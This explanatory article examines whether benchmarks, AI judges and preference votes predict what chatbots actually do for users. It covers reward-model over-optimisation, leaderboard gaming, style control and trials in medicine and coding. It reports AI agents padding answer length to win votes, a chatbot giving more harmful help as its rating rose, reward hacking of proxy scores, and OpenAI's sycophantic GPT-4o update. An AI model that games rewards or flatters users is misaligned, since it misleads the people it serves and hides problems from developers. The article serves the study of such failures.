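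The organisers then ran 20 benchmarks on the ten chatbots, and visitors to a conference and a website compared their answers blind. The ratings are based on 795 votes. Nvidia's own chatbot, which the company had trained from the same base model, served as a reference. To put the benchmarks on one scale, the organisers measured how far each chatbot had come from the base model towards Nvidia's:

progress = 100 × (score − base model's score) / (Nvidia's score − base model's score)

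On MMLU-Pro, for example, the base model scored 34.2 and Nvidia's chatbot scored 64.3. A chatbot that scores 54.8 has gained 20.6 of the 30.1 points between them, or 68%. Each chatbot's overall progress is the median of these percentages over 12 benchmarks. The best chatbot, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 76%.

Across the ten chatbots, progress and human rating had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. Style control barely changed this (0.72). Individual benchmarks differed widely.

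| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with human rating |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Users' requests, graded by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult questions, graded by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten chatbots, Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.73. WildBench's interval, 0.80 to 0.99, is narrow enough to show a strong relation. Neither mathematics correlation can be distinguished from zero.

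A chatbot can do well on a mathematics test and still get a low rating from people. The agent Muse Spark 1.3 trained its chatbot on long worked solutions, and the chatbot scored 66.7 on AIME, against 21.7 for Nvidia's chatbot with its reasoning mode off. Visitors to the website ranked Muse Spark's chatbot eighth of ten. The training that helped it with competition problems also left visitors with short or forced replies. The website hid its reasoning from them, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the whole length limit, so the site had to request a final answer separately.

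Voters usually preferred the longer answer, which won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The chatbots' median answer length correlated with their ratings at 0.78 before style control. Answer length alone would therefore have predicted the ranking about as well as 12 benchmarks combined. The preference for longer answers may partly reflect quality, since the shortest answers were often incomplete.

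In the second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot, along with the questions and both answers, and had three more days to improve it. The organisers repeated the benchmarks and collected new votes. Nvidia's chatbot took part in both rounds unchanged, so the change in another chatbot's gap to Nvidia's shows whether people liked that chatbot more than before. With style control, eight of the ten gaps narrowed, and the median gain was 28 points.

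These rating gains had no visible relation to changes in benchmark progress (the correlation was −0.19). The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of progress. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of progress. Much of that loss came from formatting. On GPQA, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, up from 80 in the first round. In the general-factor model, omitting that line lowers u but not G, because a person can understand the answer without it.

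The length of the chatbots' answers changed too. DeepSeek's agent raised its chatbot's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever". In the published figures for all ten chatbots, the change in median length and the change in rating have a Spearman correlation of 0.61, even though style control had adjusted the ratings for length. Ten chatbots are too few to rule out chance, and there are exceptions. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers as long as before, and GPT-6 Astra's chatbot kept its place with much shorter ones.

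The correlation of −0.19 is weak evidence that score gains never bring preference gains, because its interval runs from −0.73 to 0.50. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points, so voters had little improvement to notice. The votes are also imprecise, with published margins that imply an uncertainty of roughly 60 points in each chatbot's change. Only the gains of 172 and 98 points clearly exceed it. The correlation between progress and rating across the chatbots fell from 0.72 to 0.30 after style control, but with ten chatbots a fall of that size could be chance. WildBench still correlated with the ratings at 0.79. Each agent trained only one chatbot, and all ten came from the same base model, so another base model or a second attempt might give different results.

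The result fits the general-factor calculation, in which scores and ratings correlate strongly across models but changes in scores barely correlate with changes in ratings. A developer who used the 12 benchmarks to decide whether the second round was worthwhile would have kept GPT-6 Astra's new version, which gained 11 points of progress but only 6 in rating, and rejected MiniMax's.

Higher ratings did not guarantee safer chatbots either. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, such as how to commit a crime, and lower scores are safer. MiniMax's chatbot worsened from 2.6 to 24.5 as its rating rose, while DeepSeek's improved from 12.2 to 1.2 with an even larger rise in rating. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety, and visitors who ask about recipes or homework would not notice such a change.

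### Training a chatbot towards an automated score

The agents in *RSI Arena* could pursue whatever they thought would help. Whether people will like a chatbot more as its score rises is a more pressing question when developers train it to raise one particular score, as they routinely do with reward models. A reward model is a language model that has learned, usually from people's choices between answers, to score any answer. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

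Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether chatbots trained in this way become more popular. The chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine well-regarded reward models scored every answer. For each reward model, the team paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with another of the 16. They trained nine copies of the chatbot, one per reward model, to produce answers more like the first and less like the second. The copies differed only in the reward model, so any difference in their popularity must come from it or from chance. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine copies and three unaltered models.

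The team also tested the reward models on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a set of tests that includes 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on the answers of 20 models. The team measured response-level agreement by accuracy, the share of these comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the voter chose. It also ranked the 20 models by each reward model's verdicts and calculated the system-level correlation between this ranking and the human one. LMArena's summary of the study, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, lists both results for difficult questions.

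| Reward model | Rating of the trained chatbot | Accuracy on single comparisons | Spearman correlation across 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
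| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Nine copies of the chatbot each learned from the answers that a different reward model scored highest. The original chatbot had a rating of 1178. Five copies were rated higher, by up to 38 points, which means that people would prefer the best copy to the original in about 55% of comparisons. The other four showed no gain in preference, with ratings slightly lower than the original's but within the margin of error.

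Accuracy on single comparisons was the best predictor of which of the trained chatbots people would like. Across all votes, its Pearson correlation with the chatbots' ratings was 0.77, while the system-level correlations had almost no predictive value. The table covers only difficult questions, where the figures were 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for the system-level correlation. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did, but it matched people's choices in only 56.6% of single comparisons, and the chatbot trained with it did not improve.

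The training method explains much of this. The reward model has to choose among 16 answers to one question, all written by the same chatbot. Twenty different models are easy to rank because they differ in general capability, but these answers hardly differ in that way. Their differences in correctness, completeness and wording are small, and only accuracy on single answers shows whether the reward model can detect them. LMArena suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking models. A benchmark's 0.95 correlation with human votes is therefore no evidence that its judge would be a good training target.

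Frick and colleagues also split the votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy questions. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the final ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that training exploits whatever weaknesses a reward model has. A reward model that judges most answers very well but gives high scores to bad code might then lead a chatbot to learn to write bad code.

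RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, predicted the votes poorly. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one, in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher. Among the nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with less popular chatbots. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range, which would weaken any correlation. That alone would not make the correlation negative, but with only nine models, chance could.

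Small samples also limit the positive findings. For a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures and categories and highlighted the best result, which tends to exaggerate its strength. They tested only one small chatbot and one training method, which learns from a fixed set of answers. Methods that keep generating new answers during training give the chatbot more chances to exploit the reward model.

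*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old test with a harder one. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and on most items the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Scores on the two versions agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their reward models to the first version.

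RewardBench 2 then checked whether its scores predict how useful a reward model is. In one check, a chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and the reward model chose the answer that would be graded. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. With so many reward models, this figure is much more certain than a correlation from nine or ten cases.

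Results were worse when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a chatbot. Reward models with very low scores produced poor chatbots, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots that were about equally good. Some of the top scorers did badly because their developers had built them from a different model than the chatbot in training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a good reward model to their own chatbot's model instead of using the finished reward model. Both checks measured performance on benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, so neither shows whether people would like the chatbots more.

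### When further training makes a chatbot worse

A reward model's score reflects both an answer's quality and the model's error, so choosing the highest-scoring answer favours good answers but also overrated ones. A large overestimate is unlikely with only two answers, but a thousand may well include a bad one that scores very highly. The result is over-optimisation, in which the automated score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to represent levels off and then falls.

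Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because asking people about every stage of training would have cost too much, they let a large reward model stand in for them and treated its numbers as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its verdicts, and then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy. At first the proxy's numbers and the true reward rose together. Later the proxy's numbers kept rising while the true reward levelled off and fell. When they chose the best of many answers, the true reward followed this curve:

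true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the chatbot would normally write, and the true reward starts at 0. The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the damage from exploiting errors. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, it rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to 0 at d = 10. Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the true reward began to fall.

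On such a curve, a higher proxy score means a better chatbot only up to the peak. Further optimisation raises the score but makes the chatbot worse, even though the reward model has not changed.

Frick and colleagues found over-optimisation with real tasks as well. They had reward models pick one program from up to 32 attempts at a programming problem and ran the programs to see whether they worked. With many of the reward models, the chosen program became less likely to work once the number of attempts passed a certain point.

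Their simplest baseline was a reward model that favours the longer answer. It agreed with voters on 59.8% of the comparisons on difficult questions, more often than three of the nine reward models in the table. But it told a working program from a faulty one only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. A developer who checked it only against votes could mistake it for a usable reward model. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) showed that AI judges also occasionally score replies that ignore what the other person said above sensible ones, though the strongest judge tested seldom did.

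These are cases of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The general-factor model shows why this can happen. When developers aren't trying to raise the test score, models with high scores mostly have a high G. Once developers target the score, they raise it in whatever way is easiest, which is often by increasing u.

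### Gaming a human leaderboard

Human ratings contain errors too, and a developer can exploit them by measuring several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The largest of ten random errors from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the highest rating will be about 15 points too high. At the top of the current leaderboard, 15 points are enough to move up several places without any improvement in the model.

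*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that the site let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much luck contributes, in which researchers submitted the same version of a Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, which runs the site. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, because each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, and two such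 ratings typically differ by about as much as these did. But if a company can submit two identical versions and publish only the higher rating, noise alone would add 6 points on average.

The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing twenty, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

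Repeating the calculation for ten equal versions with 50 gives an independent estimate of the advantage from picking the highest score. The largest of 50 random errors is on average 2.25 standard errors above zero. On the September 2026 leaderboard, a model with about 27,000 votes had a margin of error of 5 points, which suggests a standard error of nearly 8 points at 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal versions would then gain about 17 points, somewhat more than LMArena's estimate and far less than 100. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much visitors like the versions.

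New votes reduce the advantage, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to them. If a company's chosen version starts 15 points too high and then receives as many new votes as it had in testing, the error falls to about 8 points, or to zero if the site discards the test votes. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This deals with luck in the published rating, but Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had a different objection to an earlier reply from the site. He argued that keeping the other versions' scores secret encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how well they are really doing.

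When the versions do differ, choosing the best one is useful, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find it. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may be real, but the winner is the version that visitors to LMArena's site prefer, which may not be the one a company's other users would choose.

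Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows that a model's score and users' opinions of it can diverge. In April 2025 it reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users because it didn't seem better to them than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the version on the leaderboard was apparently not quite the one available to the public. Meta had used a variant "optimized for conversationality". The votes may have measured that variant fairly, but they were misleading about the model the public could use.

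A company can also train on the kind of questions that Chatbot Arena's visitors ask. Of the questions Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, whose questions also come from the site, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU did not rise with the share of Arena data; they were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

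The win rate more than doubled without any gain in the knowledge that MMLU tests, as the general-factor model predicts when u rises and G doesn't. But an AI judge decided the wins on Arena-Hard, and LMArena points out that no humans voted. The extra data may have taught the model to answer Arena-Hard's kind of question in a way that people also prefer, or only in a way that the judge rewards. Singh and colleagues would have had to put the three copies on Chatbot Arena to find out.

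## Does human preference stand for what a chatbot does for its users?

A vote on Chatbot Arena records which of two answers a visitor preferred, not whether the answer was true or whether the visitor went on to make a good decision. Even an automated score that predicted votes perfectly would leave out the same information. How much this matters depends on which qualities voters favor, how much their preferences differ, and whether preference predicts results that researchers can measure directly, such as a correct diagnosis.

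### What voters reward

Voters tend to prefer longer answers, as they did in *RSI Arena*. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), paid annotators also rated longer answers higher, up to the length at which the answers became repetitive.

Style control adjusts human ratings for such preferences by adding one term for each feature of style to the difference between the models' ξ in the Bradley–Terry model. If P is the chance that model A beats model B, then

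log(P / (1 − P)) = ξ of A − ξ of B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, bold passages or list items. A common choice is to divide the difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 words against 10 counts the same as 600 against 300. Each γ measures how strongly voters reward that feature. A computer estimates the γ and ξ values together from all the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by ξ alone.

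Suppose A writes 600 words where B writes 300. The length difference, as a share of the total, is 300/900, or 0.33. If γ for length is 1.2, length adds 0.4 to the right-hand side, and people choose A in 60% of comparisons even if the two models have the same ξ. The ordinary formula would put A about 70 points ahead, while style control would give the two models equal scores.

Style control can separate the effect of length from that of content only because the length of a model's answers varies. If every answer from model A were exactly twice as long as its rival's, nobody could tell from the votes whether people liked A's length or its content. Style control is also limited to features that a program can count, such as headings, which makes it hard to adjust for a confident tone.

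### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. The models wrote some answers under a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, some under one to sound cautious and unsure, and some with neither. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

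| Instruction to the model | Error rate according to crowd workers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers judged the authoritative answers to be the most accurate of the three kinds, while the researchers judged them to be the least accurate. The crowd workers found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative ones. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

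The sample included only about 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could easily be chance. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance. The researchers rated the answers themselves, knowing what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

In another experiment, one group of annotators marked errors in 900 answers and a different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. People may notice every refusal but only some of the false statements, which would explain the difference. Ratings also correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed, although people may describe good answers as assertive.

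All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes on such tasks. But a reader who does not check a claim must still judge it mostly by how it sounds. In a more recent medical trial, one participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### When voters and AI judges share a bias

If an AI judge also likes confident answers, it will agree with voters more often, and the agreement will look like evidence that the judge is good. The general-factor calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let Q be the real quality of a model's answers and S their confident tone, both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The judge and the voters each give both a weight of 0.6:

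judge's score = 0.6 × Q + 0.6 × S + u

human rating = 0.6 × Q + 0.6 × S + v

If the remainders u and v are unrelated to anything else, the judge's score and the human rating correlate at 0.72 (0.36 from quality plus 0.36 from tone), although each correlates with quality at only 0.6. If the judge and the voters ignored tone and instead made unrelated errors of the same size, each would still correlate with quality at 0.6, but their correlation with each other would fall to 0.36. The shared bias therefore doubles their correlation without making either more accurate.

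Correcting human votes for style can make an automated judge look worse. If style control removed tone from the human rating, the rating's correlation with quality would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, but its correlation with the uncorrected judge would fall from 0.72 to 0.45. A developer who chose the human rating that agreed best with the judge would choose the uncorrected one, which is less accurate. When the judge is more biased than the voters, correcting the judge can raise agreement, as it did for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

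To detect a shared bias, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on impressions, such as an expert's fact-check. Running the code is enough for programming questions, and it exposed the length-based reward model that Frick and colleagues tested.

### Differences between voters

An Arena rating is an average over many people, few of whom may share the average taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using only models that the person had judged.

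The result depended heavily on the rating formula. With Elo ratings, the average Spearman correlation between users' personal rankings and the overall rankings was 0.43, and about 70% of users had a correlation below 0.5. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail to capture what most individuals prefer, and suggest that Bradley–Terry may be more sensitive to personal taste.

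Random error is a more likely explanation for much of this. These users asked 59 different questions on average, and the data cover 20 models, so a typical user judged each model only about six times. A win share from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, or roughly 140 rating points for evenly matched models. If everyone had the same taste and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 120 points, a personal rating would have a reliability of 120²/(120² + 140²), or 0.42. Personal rankings would then correlate with the overall ranking at only about 0.65, the square root of 0.42. The observed correlation of 0.43 is lower, so users' tastes may really differ, but by much less than that figure alone suggests.

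The Bradley–Terry figure is even harder to interpret. If a model has won all its comparisons with one user, no finite Bradley–Terry rating fits best, because a higher rating always fits the votes better. In the Elo calculation, no single vote can move a rating by more than 32 points, so a few lucky wins distort it less. Both calculations were based on the same votes, so the users' tastes cannot explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

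### Rising standards

People's standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes that rejected both answers as bad averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

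Harder questions could also produce this rise, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the questions. A change in who votes could not fully explain it, since the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The researchers identified voters by internet address, which several people may share, but this is unlikely to produce a trend.

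The order of the models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The paper shows how this could happen if voters reject both answers when the better one falls below some threshold, and otherwise pick the better one. Suppose a voter rates two answers 60 and 50. With a threshold of 55, the voter picks the first. If the threshold rises to 65, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better.

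Rising standards therefore do little harm to a leaderboard, but they can make a forecast of satisfaction wrong. If a developer trained an AI judge on verdicts from 2023 to tell acceptable answers from bad ones, a year later the judge would overestimate how many answers satisfy people, even if it still ranked models correctly. Developers can correct for this by continuing to collect votes on some unchanged models and subtracting the trend they share. When the researchers estimated this trend from other models' votes, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

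### An update that users seemed to like

In April 2025, preference and automated tests both supported a release that OpenAI soon withdrew. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

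*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI on 2 May 2025, describes what went wrong with the update. The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

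The problem came partly from training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People may well approve of a flattering answer when they read it, even if months of such answers would harm them. The automated tests could not reveal the problem because none of them measured it. The agreement between tests and users therefore gave OpenAI confidence in the update but did not show that it was good for people.

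### Medical decisions

Researchers can avoid relying on impressions by giving people a task with a known answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that did this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having them at home. They then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

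Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

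Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. The participant's opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, participants often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models could also give inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

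Two kinds of automated test failed to predict these results. The first was MedQA, a fixed-answer test made from medical licensing questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The scores were largely unrelated to the users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. In the second test, language models played the patients in place of human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, and their results for individual scenarios had no visible relation to the participants' results.

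The comparison did not include preference votes, so it does not show whether votes would have done better. It also covers only three models from 2024, whose users performed about equally well, so it provides little evidence about whether MedQA can rank models. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms might help people more, but a multiple-choice test would not measure that skill because each question already contains the information needed.

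MedQA scores may be a poor guide to how models handle real cases, even without a patient in the conversation. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, matched each MedQA question to ten real patient records that called for the same diagnosis or drug. They tested seven models on both. GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. Across the seven models, the two sets of published scores have a Pearson correlation of −0.06, with a wide interval (−0.78 to 0.73) because there are so few models. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, which lowered its score, but the correlation is still only 0.18 without it.

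### Answering questions with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues may have found such a large gap because MedQA and their scenarios are different tasks. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed this difference by using the same questions to test models alone and people chatting with them. The 396 questions came from MMLU and covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question 50 times on their own. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered some questions unaided and others after chatting with one of the two models, and earned ten cents for every correct answer.

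The gap between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it depended on how the researchers tested the model alone. Benchmarks often require a model to reply with only the letter of the correct option. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer more naturally, in their own words, the average difference fell to 10 points.

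GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models answered on their own. When people used the models, the difference was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out part of a question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. They also noticed some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes. The automated score correctly predicted which model would help people more, but greatly overestimated the difference.

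A model's own accuracy was worse at predicting which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If users had been as accurate as the model on every question, random error would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94. The correlation between the model's accuracy and how much it improved people's answers was even lower, about 0.27.

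Chang and colleagues then trained a language model on part of their data to imitate the participants. The training raised the correlation between the accuracy predicted from its conversations and real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points. This suggests that the simulated patients in the medical trial failed partly because nobody had trained them on how real patients talk. An automated score can account for the user's part in a conversation, but only after someone has observed enough real users. ChatBench did not test whether preference would have predicted the results.

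### Programming with an assistant

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both benchmark scores and signs of preference in a study of 243 programmers, who had 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could. Some worked alone. The others had a chat window or an autocomplete tool, which suggests code as the programmer types. The models behind these assistants ranged in strength from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-4o.

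People without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. They were 78 seconds faster with GPT-3.5 and 64 seconds faster with CodeLlama-34B, though only the gain with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. With the weakest model, CodeLlama-7B, they were 10 seconds slower. People worked faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7B, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34B, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. People were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and no assistant significantly increased the number of tasks completed.

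Mozannar and colleagues measured preference by how often people accepted autocomplete suggestions, how often they copied code from the chat, and how helpful they said the assistant was. Of the three models that people used for both autocomplete and chat, CodeLlama-34B came last on all three measures, behind the weaker CodeLlama-7B. People accepted 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7B and 15% for GPT-3.5. Participants complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat version was slow, taking about ten seconds to reply instead of five. The delay annoyed people but did not noticeably slow their work.

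The benchmark therefore predicted how these three models ranked by speed, but preference did not. The evidence is weak, because the preference and speed rankings disagreed on only one pair of neighbouring models, and only 25 to 35 people used each version of an assistant. Accepting a suggestion is also different from voting for one of two complete answers. Still, waiting time could plausibly lead people to dislike an assistant that helps them.

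HumanEval also had a weakness as a benchmark. Participants' tasks included some of its algorithmic problems, and people with an assistant were 11% slower on algorithmic problems than people without one, though 26% faster at rearranging data. These differences are only suggestive, but they show how a model could do well on a benchmark's questions and still be most useful for something else.

### Forecasting the effects of a change

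*The RealHumanEval* compares a benchmark with the preferences of people using the same tool. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) compared a specialised benchmark with the Arena leaderboard to find out which models best predict what will happen when an organisation changes how it works. For example, a bank might replace some call-centre staff with an AI voice agent and then find that more customers have to call twice.

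In the benchmark, models forecast the effects of such changes on 14 simulated banks. For each effect, a model gives a range meant to contain the result four times out of five. The penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance from the range to any result outside it. If the result is 5, a forecast of 2 to 4 receives a penalty of 2 + 10 × 1 = 12, while the wider forecast of 0 to 8 receives 8. Models therefore do best by giving narrow ranges only when they have good reason to.

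The same models then forecast the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made. Siddiqui and Perera disguised the organisations and excluded cases in which a model seemed to have prior information about the result. Across 12 models, the benchmark ranking and the ranking on real changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.92.

| Ranking | Pairs of models in the same order as on real changes |
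|---|---|
| RehearsalBench | 89% |
| Price per word fragment of output | 67% |
| Arena leaderboard | 60% |

The targeted benchmark predicted the outcome well, while general human preference, as measured by Arena, did little better than guessing (60% against 50%). But Arena listed only 11 of the models, too few to tell whether there was no relation or a moderate one. Siddiqui and Perera also added the Arena comparison after seeing the results, because their original plan allowed it only if the leaderboard listed every model. The differences between models on the real changes were also uncertain.

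RehearsalBench had an advantage because it tested almost the same skill as the real cases. Part of that skill is knowing how wide a range to give in a forecast, which a visitor comparing two recipes on Arena never sees. The outcome measured was also the accuracy of the models' own forecasts, which nobody acted on, so the result does not show that managers would make better decisions with the top-ranked model.

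### Live experiments

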